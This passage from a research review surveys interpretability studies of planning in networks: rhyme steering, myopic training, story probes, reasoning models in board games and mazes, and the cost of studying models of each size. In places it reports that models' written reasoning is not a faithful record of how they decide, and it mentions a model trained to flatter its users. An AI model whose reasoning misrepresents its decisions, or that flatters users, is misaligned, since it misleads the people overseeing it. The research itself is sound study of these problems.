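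Hanna and Ameisen asked nearly the same question and got a nearly negative answer. Three differences could explain this. First, their test kept the first line in view and the steering on, so the model had a strong push towards the new rhyme whatever the second line said. A weak hint in the second line would hardly show against that push, but it would show in the regeneration test, where the model has only the hint. Second, they steered with features picked out by a simple rule, which they say misses many of the relevant ones. Maar and colleagues used the whole average difference between two groups of lines, at the best layer for each model. Third, Hanna and Ameisen tested only Qwen3 models, and none of the three studies found that a Qwen3 model uses the line break.

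A line can also pass the regeneration test without a plan at its start, because the test removes only the last word and the two or three words before it can be enough to produce the rhyme. For example, "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light" with or without such a plan. This would fit the short-range "in the night" features that Hanna and Ameisen found. It also fits Maar and colleagues' finding that two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B carry most of the steering effect (59% to 93% in four examples). These heads attend to the end of the first line from every word of the second, but they usually affect the choice of word only towards the end.

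Small models probably prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words of a line, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku restructured its whole line around a new last word. Haiku would also end on a particular word that researchers had chosen. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The open-weight models seem mostly to plan a sound, and larger models may be better at choosing the exact word in advance.

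Maar and colleagues also tested articles, using pairs of answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" in all 23 models, which again looks more favorable than Hanna and Ameisen's result. But a shift in frequency is easier to produce than a reliable choice of the right article, and Hanna and Ameisen could also produce such a shift in 4B and 8B models by boosting features.

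A question about keys gives better evidence. Seven keys minus four leaves three, so the answer should begin "there are". For one such prompt, steering Gemma-3-27B towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. The steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb, because the model never wrote "1" when Maar and colleagues only added "is" to the prompt. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt, however, and on average it changed the number in less than 10% of cases.

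In all three studies, signs of planning get stronger as models of the same family get larger, although the sign differs from study to study and the increase can be sudden, as in Gemma at 27 billion parameters.

### Whether models prepare for later words in ordinary text

Rhyming forces a model to look ahead in a way that most sentences don't. Before anyone had traced how a model writes a rhyming couplet, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked the more general question in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Earlier work had shown that a probe can often predict a later word from a model's present activations. They considered two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next word because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next word also happens to help with later words.

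A later token can read the activations of earlier ones, so when the model predicts token 10 badly, training also adjusts what it computed at token 3. Only this part of training pushes the model to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed it by training "myopic" copies of a model, in which errors at later tokens cannot change the computation at earlier ones. A myopic copy can still read all the earlier activations, so if it predicts worse than the ordinary model, the difference measures how much the ordinary model gains from preparing. They call this difference the myopia gap.

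They first built a task in which preparation should pay. Each token is a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ the right answer at token $n$ is

$$y_n=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

and otherwise it is just $x_n$. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at every token in case a later one needs it. An ordinary network did this, and probes found the value on each token after the first layer. When every answer was a sum, its error was 0.0074, while the myopic copy scored 1.26, which is no better than always answering zero. The ordinary network prepared even when only one answer in a hundred was a sum.

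On real text, the ordinary model did only slightly better than the myopic copy. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on web passages. Its prediction error was 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic copy and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens. Reading earlier tokens therefore reduced the error by about 2.05, and only 0.12 of that, or 6%, depended on preparing for later tokens. The researchers also trained a new network only to predict the next word, while letting it read the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its error was 3.26, so the ordinary model loses almost no accuracy on the next word by preparing for later ones.

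The gap grew with size in the Pythia models and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. This comparison is less clean than the one on GPT-2 because the runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way.

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to understand, since everything they compute serves the next word. Such models could still plan. A model that represents "accountant" in order to write "an" improves its next word, so myopic training would reward this. Pre-caching overlaps only partly with planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and a model with a small myopia gap could still make many small plans.

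### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. They trained small transformers either to continue strings from an artificial grammar or to find a path through a graph. Instead of a probe, they used an auxiliary network that sums up all of the activations on the prompt as one of 256 codes. Another such network turned the final activation at each later token into one of 64 codes. They then counted how often the codes occur together and computed the mutual information,

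$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if knowing the prompt's code tells one nothing about the later one. The codes throw away a great deal, so only comparisons within one experiment mean anything.

In the grammar, where each symbol depends mostly on its neighbours, there was a fifth as much information about the tenth generated token as about the first. In path-finding, the information stayed high along the whole route. On short paths, the prompt's activations held more information about the second node to choose than about the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to a person working backward from the goal.

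They also built graphs with two correct paths and at least one decoy, a path of the same length that leaves the start but ends elsewhere. The activations held more information about the correct path the network did not take than about a decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on longer ones, where the network was right only 60% of the time. A network that works backward from the goal, as Brinkmann's does, would pass along both correct paths and never follow a decoy, so this result need not mean that this network weighs the two correct paths against each other.

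Their experiment on natural text was much more limited. It shows that an eight-layer model's choice of the next token depends mostly on its last layers and on the most recent words, but it doesn't measure look-ahead.

### Stories

Ma and Rui ran their probes on ordinary text as a control, and the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. That doesn't rule out vaguer expectations about what will happen in a story.

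Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe could predict from a prompt which animal would appear in a model's story, and they called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with the opening sentences of children's stories. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal well for Llama-3-8B and two of the Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories for every model, and most stories kept their original animal. The sentences also showed little sign that the models had prepared for the animal, because nothing before "fox" in "a small, curious fox" requires a fox.

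*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied planning further ahead. Four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, gpt-6-sol, marked 23,355 events in the stories and labeled each as changing a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these. Human readers checked 30 of the stories and accepted 92% of the events. The study then used a probe at the end of each event to predict the kinds of events still to come.

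In all four models, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than guessing from overall frequencies did. Because the story so far also gives clues about what comes next, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the text alone, as represented by a separate embedding model. The probes beat this predictor only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For later events, the probes may have picked up only the situation the story had already set up, such as a quarrel that someone will have to settle.

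Steering OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for relationship events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering it the opposite way lowered their share by 24. Stronger steering had larger effects but made more of the stories repetitive or incoherent. In Gemma-4-31B, whose activations had given the best predictions, steering in either direction reduced relationship events, and much of the text degenerated.

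Jung and colleagues rightly do not take the OLMo result as evidence of planning. They steered the model towards relationships at every token of the story, which would produce more events about relationships whether or not the model ever represents the next event before writing it.

### Why planning is rare

The simplest explanation is that ordinary text seldom rewards planning. Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis and the grammar experiment both suggest this. If the features that predict the next word also help predict later words, a model gains little by computing anything extra. Training on next-word prediction doesn't prevent planning, though, since even small transformers learn to prepare when a task requires it, as the sums and paths did.

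Hanna and Ameisen add that planning demands a lot of a model, which has to represent the goal and also learn, separately for each kind of goal, which earlier words suit it. The features that turn "accountant" into "an" don't help it write a couplet. A model would then learn to plan only after it had exhausted the easier ways of reducing its error. This would explain why planning appears first in frequent constructions and why it increases with model size, since a larger model has room for rarer skills.

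They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. Under teacher forcing, a model in training always continues from the correct text, whatever it predicted, so its mistakes don't affect what follows. Suppose the text has "an accountant" and the model predicts "a". Training penalises that one mistake, then supplies "an", which makes the noun easy to predict. A model writing on its own would have to continue from "a" and might end up with the wrong noun or bad grammar. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own output.

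There is little evidence for this. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training after next-word prediction, generally scored higher on planning than the base versions. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" in the dog problems. They attribute this to differences in training material, since tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Instruction tuning also makes a model more likely to write a couplet when asked, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of tuning on planning.

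Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained some networks to predict several tokens at once instead of one. This made no consistent difference to how far ahead the networks' activations reached, though accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on long paths and was slightly lower on short ones. The tokens to predict still came from the correct text, so these networks never had to continue from their own mistakes either. A fair test would train one copy of a model on human couplets and another on rewards for its own couplets, then repeat the steering experiments on both. None of the three rhyme studies did this.

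## Language models that write out their search

Reasoning models write a long text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. In a board game, the text may go through candidate moves, the opponent's replies and the model's responses to them, so a reader can follow what looks like a search without using probes. But a model could write such a text and still choose its move some other way. To find out whether the answer depends on the text, researchers have to change the text and check whether the answer changes.

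Four studies from 2026 bear on this, all using models released between September 2024 and late 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder problems and may use their text differently, so the results can't be assumed to apply to them.

### From text to tree

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game is much rarer online than chess or Go, so a model is less likely to be playing from memory. Psychologists have also already estimated how far ahead people look when they play it.

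The tournament had 27 entrants and 1,404 games. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants whose full text was available. These were versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen3, along with Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest, from December 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two levels of reasoning effort. These 14 entrants produced 9,696 reasoning texts.

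GPT-5 then read each text and listed every move the player had explicitly considered. A square counts as a first move only if the player proposes it as its own next move, and a reply goes under the move it answers. Remarks about pieces already on the board don't count. Suppose a model playing White writes the following (an invented example, in which each pair gives row and column, counting from zero):

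"I could play (2,4). Black might answer at (1,3). Or Black blocks at (2,2), and then I take (1,5). Another idea is (0,3). I'll go with (2,4)."

The tree for this text is:

- (2,4), a first move
  - (1,3), a reply by Black
  - (2,2), another reply by Black
    - (1,5), White's answer
- (0,3), a first move with nothing below it

GPT-5 would write this search tree as the nested list [[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2), [(1,5)]]], [(0,3)]]. The tree's breadth is the number of first moves, here two, and its depth is the length of the longest line, here three half-moves. To check the method, a person converted 140 of the texts into trees by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the human one exactly in 75% of cases, and the rest typically differed by one move.

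### Search depth in models and people

Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B won more games and produced larger trees at high reasoning effort than at medium. But the trees were shallow, and the longest line in a text averaged only 1.78 half-moves across the entrants. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48.

People look further ahead in the same game. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, estimates that people search four to six half-moves ahead, and further as their skill increases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures of depth are not quite equivalent. For the language models, depth is the number of moves ahead named in the text. People's search can't be observed directly, so the psychologists fitted a search program to their moves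 and measured the program's depth. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) had checked such a program against people's choices, response times and eye movements. The gap is large enough that people probably do search deeper, but its exact size means little.

Among the language models, search breadth predicted win rate, but depth did not after controlling for breadth. This is weak evidence, because there were only 14 entrants and those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply. The individual moves provide better evidence.

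### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues asked which rule best predicts a model's move from its tree. All the rules they compared start from a score $h(s)$ for a position $s$. The score adds points for pieces near the centre and for unblocked twos, threes and fours in a line, and subtracts the same quantities for the opponent. They fitted the weights separately for each language model, along with a number that scales the threats of the player about to move relative to the other player's.

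The value of a position in the tree is then

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\operatorname{best}_{s'}V(s').$$

Here $s'$ runs over the positions directly below $s$, and "best" means the largest value if it is the language model's turn and the smallest if it is the opponent's. At the end of a line, $V(s)=h(s)$. A first move leading to a position of value $V$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{V}$. The rules were:

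- The full-tree rule sets $\gamma=1$, so only the ends of lines count. This is how a textbook game program passes values up a tree.
- The myopic rule sets $\gamma=0$, so each first move counts for the position right after it and everything deeper is ignored.
- The discount rule fits $\gamma$ to the data.
- The no-tree rule ignores the text and scores every legal move with $h$.

Invented scores for the example tree show how much the rules can differ. Suppose $h$ is 3 after (2,4), 2 after (0,3), −1 after (2,4) and Black's reply at (1,3), and 4 at the end of the other line that starts with (2,4). The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and gives (2,4) a probability of 73%. Under the full-tree rule, Black would reply at (1,3), so (2,4) is worth −1 and its probability falls to 5%. A player who writes out this tree and then plays (2,4) therefore appears to follow the myopic rule.

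The language models looked myopic. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data (Llama 3.3 had too few usable trees). When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The fitted $\gamma$ was near zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule. The no-tree rule predicted moves less well than the rules that used the tree, so the text contains information about the coming move.

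The example also shows a weakness in the comparison. The full-tree rule compares two positions, but Black has replied in only one of them. A reply usually helps the player who makes it, so the rule tends to give a lower score to whichever move the text examines further. If a model examines its favourite move most closely, the full-tree rule will predict badly even if the model uses its deep lines. The fitted number for the player about to move can offset some of this, but perhaps not all. The trees also record which moves a model considered but not what it wrote about them, such as "this loses".

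Chen and colleagues worried that their scoring might favour the myopic rule, so they repeated the analysis with a more neutral way of counting patterns. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model. But $\gamma$ rose from near zero to 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort, and to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so those models may give deeper lines some weight.

### Cutting paragraphs out of the text

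The causal test does not depend on any scoring rule. Chen and colleagues ran it on three of the models:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a reasoning text, noting which first move it belonged to and how deep the moves in it were.
2. The researchers deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, and then some of the others.
3. They gave the shortened text back to the model that had written it and made it choose a move at once.

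Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when more of the text was missing.

| Deleted along with the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that consider only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
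| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that consider only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written text affects the models' choices, almost entirely through the shallow paragraphs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lines but do not act on them.

The conclusion that deep lines have no effect is better supported for the final choice of move than for the whole search. A paragraph that mentions only (2,4) may contain a verdict, such as "(2,4) is clearly strongest", that the model reached by working through Black's replies. The experiment restores such a paragraph along with the other shallow ones, so the model can keep its move without seeing the lines that led to the verdict. A stricter test would delete a deep line where it occurs and have the model regenerate the text after it. If the later verdicts stayed the same, the deep line would have had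 no effect on them.

In the first row of the table, the models still played the chosen move in 40% to 68% of turns, even with everything about it removed. They may have relied on what they had written about the board before considering any moves, or worked the move out again from the position. Chen and colleagues warn that people who monitor AI systems should not treat reasoning text as a transparent record of how a model decides.

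They suggest three reasons why a model might write deep lines and then ignore them. Transformers may be bad at passing values up a tree that is scattered over thousands of words. Training may have taught the models to react to obvious threats instead. Or ignoring the deep lines may be sensible, because a model's representation of the board becomes less reliable with each move it looks ahead.

### A wrong account of the board and a right move

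Small models can misread the board before they consider any moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models from September 2024 to play noughts and crosses: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for using the right format and for choosing legal and optimal moves. The 1.5-billion-parameter model played best after training, finding an optimal move in about three quarters of the test positions.

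In one position X is to move and holds both ends of the middle row, so taking the centre wins at once. The model took the centre, but the reason it had written was wrong, because it said the centre would allow a win along a diagonal where O already held one end.

Nagar and Tan give two more examples of a false description followed by an optimal move, but both are weaker evidence. In one, the model planned for its opponent to block on a square that was already occupied. The model had only two legal moves left, and both lose, so either would have counted as optimal. In the other, it wrote that only one square was empty when six were. Four of those six hold the draw, so a random move would often have been optimal too.

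The analysis of the model's activations used far more positions. Nagar and Tan probed the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything, and compared the network before and after training. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.00 in both networks. Probes for the strategic situation, such as having a forced win or needing to block, scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it. Training made the model a much better player but did not make this strategic information easier for the probes to read.

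Training changed how the middle layers arrange the information. Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders to map the activations for all of the game's 5,478 possible positions. Before training, the map at layer 12 separated positions mainly by whose turn it was. After training, it separated them mainly by the stage of the game. It never separated them clearly by strategic situation. The model also didn't treat a board and its rotated or mirrored copy alike, choosing matching moves on only about 57% of such pairs.

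Researchers patched activations between 100 pairs of boards to find where the model settles on its move. The boards in each pair differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces, but had different best moves. Copying the activations at the answer position from one board to the other at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the first board's best move in 66 pairs. The model played that move in 10 pairs without a patch and in 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

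Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to use information already in the prompt but did not give it strategic concepts. The probes support this only for the network's state before it starts writing, so they would miss anything the model works out in the text. Memorising positions does not explain the model's performance, because it did almost as well on positions that were missing from its training in every rotation and reflection (71.9%) as on those it had trained on (72.9%). Nagar and Tan did not edit the text, so it is unclear whether the model's false descriptions ever made it lose a game.

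### Borrowed reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did edit it. They used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a maze on a 9 by 9 grid. At every step it sees the whole grid as text, writes its reasoning, and moves one square left, right, up or down.

In the main experiment, Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one step, added the beginning of the reasoning from another step where the model had chosen a different direction, and made the model choose immediately. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction it had chosen in the step the reasoning came from, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for the prompt. The result was almost the same whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the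 reasoning.

It is surprising that the first tenth of the borrowed text is enough to change the move, since the model's choice is rarely settled by then. The first tenth probably has this effect because the early part of a text mostly describes the grid. If the borrowed text puts the player somewhere else in the maze, the model seems to rely on that description more than on the actual grid. A wrong description therefore changed the move here, but not in Nagar and Tan's model.

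Adding a single sentence can also change the model's move. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway and added a sentence saying that, on a second look, the correct move was the one it currently ranked second. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in about 10% of cases. Because the added sentence gives no reason for the move, the experiment shows that the model is easily swayed by its own text, but not that it follows an argument.

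Stopping the model at many points also showed when it settled on a move. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average, then stayed fixed from about halfway through. In nearly all the cases where the text names a final choice, the model's preference had already settled, typically about 500 tokens earlier. Much of the second half of the text may therefore only check or justify a decision the model has already made.

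Changing activations worked much less well than changing words. Steering the last 12 tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing those tokens' activations at one layer with activations from another text redirected the choice in 20.8%. This is consistent with Nagar and Tan's patching result, because they changed activations at the position where the answer comes out. Okcu and colleagues left the rest of the text in place, so the model could still draw on it.

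The title of their paper refers to cases where a model has the right information and doesn't use it. In three steps where the player walked into a wall, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. To measure the gap more generally, they trained probes to estimate which state of the maze the model takes itself to be in, and a second method to estimate from its past moves how much it values each state. If $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states the probe considers possible, $a_t$ the chosen move and $g(s,a)$ the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, the gap is

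$$R=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[g(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}[g(s,a_t)].$$

In a constructed example, going up is worth 3.95 on average and the chosen move, right, is worth 2.47, a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 real steps, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Writing out its reasoning seems to help the model act on the information it has, though the value estimates are rough and predicted only 45% of the moves it made after reasoning.

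### What is settled before the writing starts

If the text matters so much, the plan should not be complete inside the network when the model starts to write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks. (They are a different team from the one that trained transformers on branching graphs.) They studied Qwen3-32B, from April 2025, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. At each token of the reasoning, they used a probe called Tele-Lens to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the text.

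On two tasks, models compute the answer through the text they write. The first task gives a string of digits and asks whether, say, the number of 2s is even or odd. Qwen3-32B does no better than chance when it has to answer directly, but gets 81% right with written reasoning. The smaller model, trained for the task, gets 98%. When that model has counted all but the last digit, the probe predicts its answer with 51% accuracy, about chance. Once the model has counted the last digit, the probe's accuracy is 97%. The second task is to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph, and there too the answer becomes readable only near the end.

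On questions of common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often detects a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. The hint is less accurate than the answer the model gives when it skips the reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than a finished plan. Even so, when they let Qwen3-32B answer immediately wherever the hint was very clear, the model skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge ones, and its accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

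The length of the text provides another test for a plan, because a model that had laid out its steps in advance should have some idea how many there will be. At the start of the text, the probe usually could not predict the length. It did well on the digit task, but there the length follows from the length of the input. Its predictions were poor on the path task, where the length depends on the distance between the two points, which the model can't read off the prompt. These results are a reason for caution about earlier reports that a model's first activations reveal the shape of its whole answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that there is no plan, since the plan could be in a form the probe can't detect.

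The digit task and the maze also differ in how early the model can favour an answer. In the digit task, even and odd remain equally likely until the last digit. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b gives its eventual move a probability of 0.34 before it writes anything, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess, so it already has a preference that writing can strengthen or overturn. Four-in-a-row is probably closer to the maze, because a model may be able to spot an open line of three without writing anything. That would help explain why Chen and colleagues' models so often repeated a move after losing everything they had written about it.

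## Choosing a model to study: small, mid-sized or frontier

The networks in the seven cases range from about a million parameters to 70 billion or more, and researchers have explained the smallest ones best. The table lists the cases roughly in order of size. The fourth column shows whether a program can compute the right answer, which lets researchers know when the network is wrong and what a good plan would contain.

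| Model | Parameters | Access to weights | Can a program compute the right answer? | What researchers found | How complete the explanation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding transformer | 1.2 million | Anyone can train a copy | Yes | It climbs from the goal towards the root | Nearly complete for paths of up to five edges, partial for longer ones |
| Sokoban network | 1.29 million | Public | Yes | It grows routes from boxes and targets, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones | Covers most steps, but 21 of 96 channels have no label |
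| Go network Leela Zero | 47 million | Public | Yes, for simple ladders | One channel carries most of the effect of a ladder breaker | Covers one tactic, and not how the network computes that channel |
| Chess network Leela | 109 million | Public | Yes, for tactical puzzles | Its choice of move depends on information about its next move | Covers some tactics, from the middle layers onward |
| Open-weight language models | 0.6 to 70 billion | Public | Only for simple tasks, such as "a" or "an" | Larger models prepare for a coming word or rhyme | Covers single prompts and a few attention heads |
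| Reasoning models | 0.5 billion and up | Public for most | Yes, for board games and mazes | Their moves depend on parts of the text they write | Covers mainly the link between text and move |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Anthropic only | No | It picks a rhyme word before it starts the line | Covers one poem at a time, and about half of the poems showed no planned word |

### Small networks

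A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them, unlike a patching result, also applies to inputs researchers have never run. For example, what Taufeeque and colleagues learned about the Sokoban network's kernels also applied to boards much larger than those it was trained on.

Even for small networks, no explanation yet covers every input. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed their path-finding network with the edges in only one order, and the Sokoban network sometimes changes its plan for unknown reasons.

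Small networks, such as the Sokoban network, which takes up about 5 MB at four bytes per parameter, also take little compute to retrain. Researchers can train copies from different random starting points to see which parts of a mechanism recur, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. They can also change the training data and get a different algorithm, as Ye and colleagues did with their graphs. Either experiment on a frontier model would mean repeating its training.

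The main drawback of a small network is that it may lack the behaviour being studied. The smallest Qwen3 model always writes "a", whatever noun follows, so there is no planning to explain. Researchers can avoid this by training a small network on a task that requires planning, but the choice of task then partly determines what they find. Brinkmann's network learned to climb trees because its training data consisted of trees, so its behaviour is weak evidence that a language model does anything similar.

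Methods that work on small networks may also fail on large ones. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers found readable features in a language model with 512 neurons in 2023, but found in 2024 and 2025 that the same strategies failed on real language models. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

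### Networks whose algorithm is already known

Researchers usually can't check whether a method has found a network's true algorithm, because nobody knows what that algorithm is. One solution is to test the method on a network built from a known program. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr for this purpose. It compiles programs into transformer weights.

Language models can now produce test cases of this kind too. In an experiment that began at MIT, GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a small network for the video game Breakout in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment and then examined the MIT team's network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. The first layer uses six units, two for the ball's direction of travel and four for the column the ball will reach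 after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle to that column.

Goworek and colleagues then gave the weights to two AI agents, one running on Astra and one on Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The agents could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried.

The Breakout network looks ahead but doesn't search. It predicts the column where the ball will land and acts on that prediction, without comparing alternatives. This makes it a useful check on methods for finding planning. A good method should find the predicted landing column, but no competing plans and no use of the bricks, which the network ignores.

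Passing this check would not prove that the method works on trained networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same game produces a network whose weights are nearly all non-zero, with a median size of 0.08, compared with 10 for the weights that Astra set. Goworek and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether results from such written networks apply to trained ones.

### Mid-sized game networks

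Leela Zero and the chess network Leela play well even without a search program, and researchers can use search to check the networks' moves. Sandmann and colleagues' study of forgotten puzzles relied on knowing the right move in each position. Nobody has a list of correct second lines for a couplet, so a similar study of poems would be much harder.

Researchers studying board-game models also have a good idea where to look for a planned move, such as the square where a piece will land, but there is no obvious place to look for a word that a language model will write ten tokens later.

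Researchers have so far explained only how Leela handles selected tactics and how Leela Zero handles simple ladders. These networks are also too large for anyone to inspect every unit by hand, the way Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the channels of their Sokoban network.

Researchers also need to know the game well. Lin and colleagues asked chess players to judge the features in their network, whereas anyone who reads English can judge whether a feature in a language model responds to animal names.

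### Frontier models

Frontier models have the behaviour people most want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word and restructures a whole line to reach it, which is more than the open-weight models did in most of the rhyme experiments.

Outsiders cannot repeat that work, because it requires reading and changing the model's activations. They can't check Anthropic's labels for the features or try the same intervention on their own poems. They also can't easily tell whether a finding about an open-weight model applies to a closed one. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about recent work on neurons, since the architectures of the leading laboratories' models are not public. testingthewaters still expects at least some of the work to transfer.

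Even with access to the weights, each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so a claim about how Claude writes poems in general needs many graphs, plus interventions on a random sample of poems. Studies of reasoning models avoid some of these problems by editing a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. This works on any model whose developer releases the full reasoning, but not on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

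### What a study costs

Each new model needs its own set of transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen avoided training their own by using public transcoders that cover Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. There were none for Qwen3-32B, so they could test that model's behaviour but not trace its circuits. Even with ready-made transcoders, they needed 40 to 140 GB of GPU memory and 3 TB of disk space. The 14-billion-parameter model's parameters take up about 28 GB of that memory, at two bytes each.

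The website Neuronpedia hosts many pre-trained auxiliary networks, including sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Olmo 3, as well as the transcoders that go with the public circuit-tracing library. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, which is enough to look for a planned word. Tracing how that word influences the words before it also requires a description of the computation between layers, which a transcoder provides.

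The available tools also influence which models researchers study. Transcoders made Qwen3 a convenient choice for Hanna and Ameisen's study of couplets, but none of the rhyme studies found that a Qwen3 model uses the line break. They might have found more planning if they had run the same experiment on Gemma-3-27B, which does use the line break.

The other large cost is the time people spend reading graphs and labelling features. AI models can already do some of this on small networks:

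- In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Astra and Opus 5.5 each looked at the weights of four small game-playing networks three times, and both named the right game every time. When the team shuffled the weights, the answers fell to chance.
- On three new games that the team had invented, Astra could work out where objects appear on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows. It mostly missed how the games work.
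- According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the MIT researchers found that Astra could list exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text in three language models with 7.2 million parameters each. Given two versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, it failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which one flattered its users. With a tool for inspecting attention, it succeeded on all three pairs.

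Reading weights without tools quickly gets harder as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The Sokoban network has more than 370 times as many weights as the larger of those sizes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the model's reading as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations, which fits its tendency to name a familiar game when the mechanics are new. For now, AI agents are more useful for running experiments on a planning network, as the Station agents did on Sokoban, than for working out its algorithm from the weights.

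### Whether findings carry over

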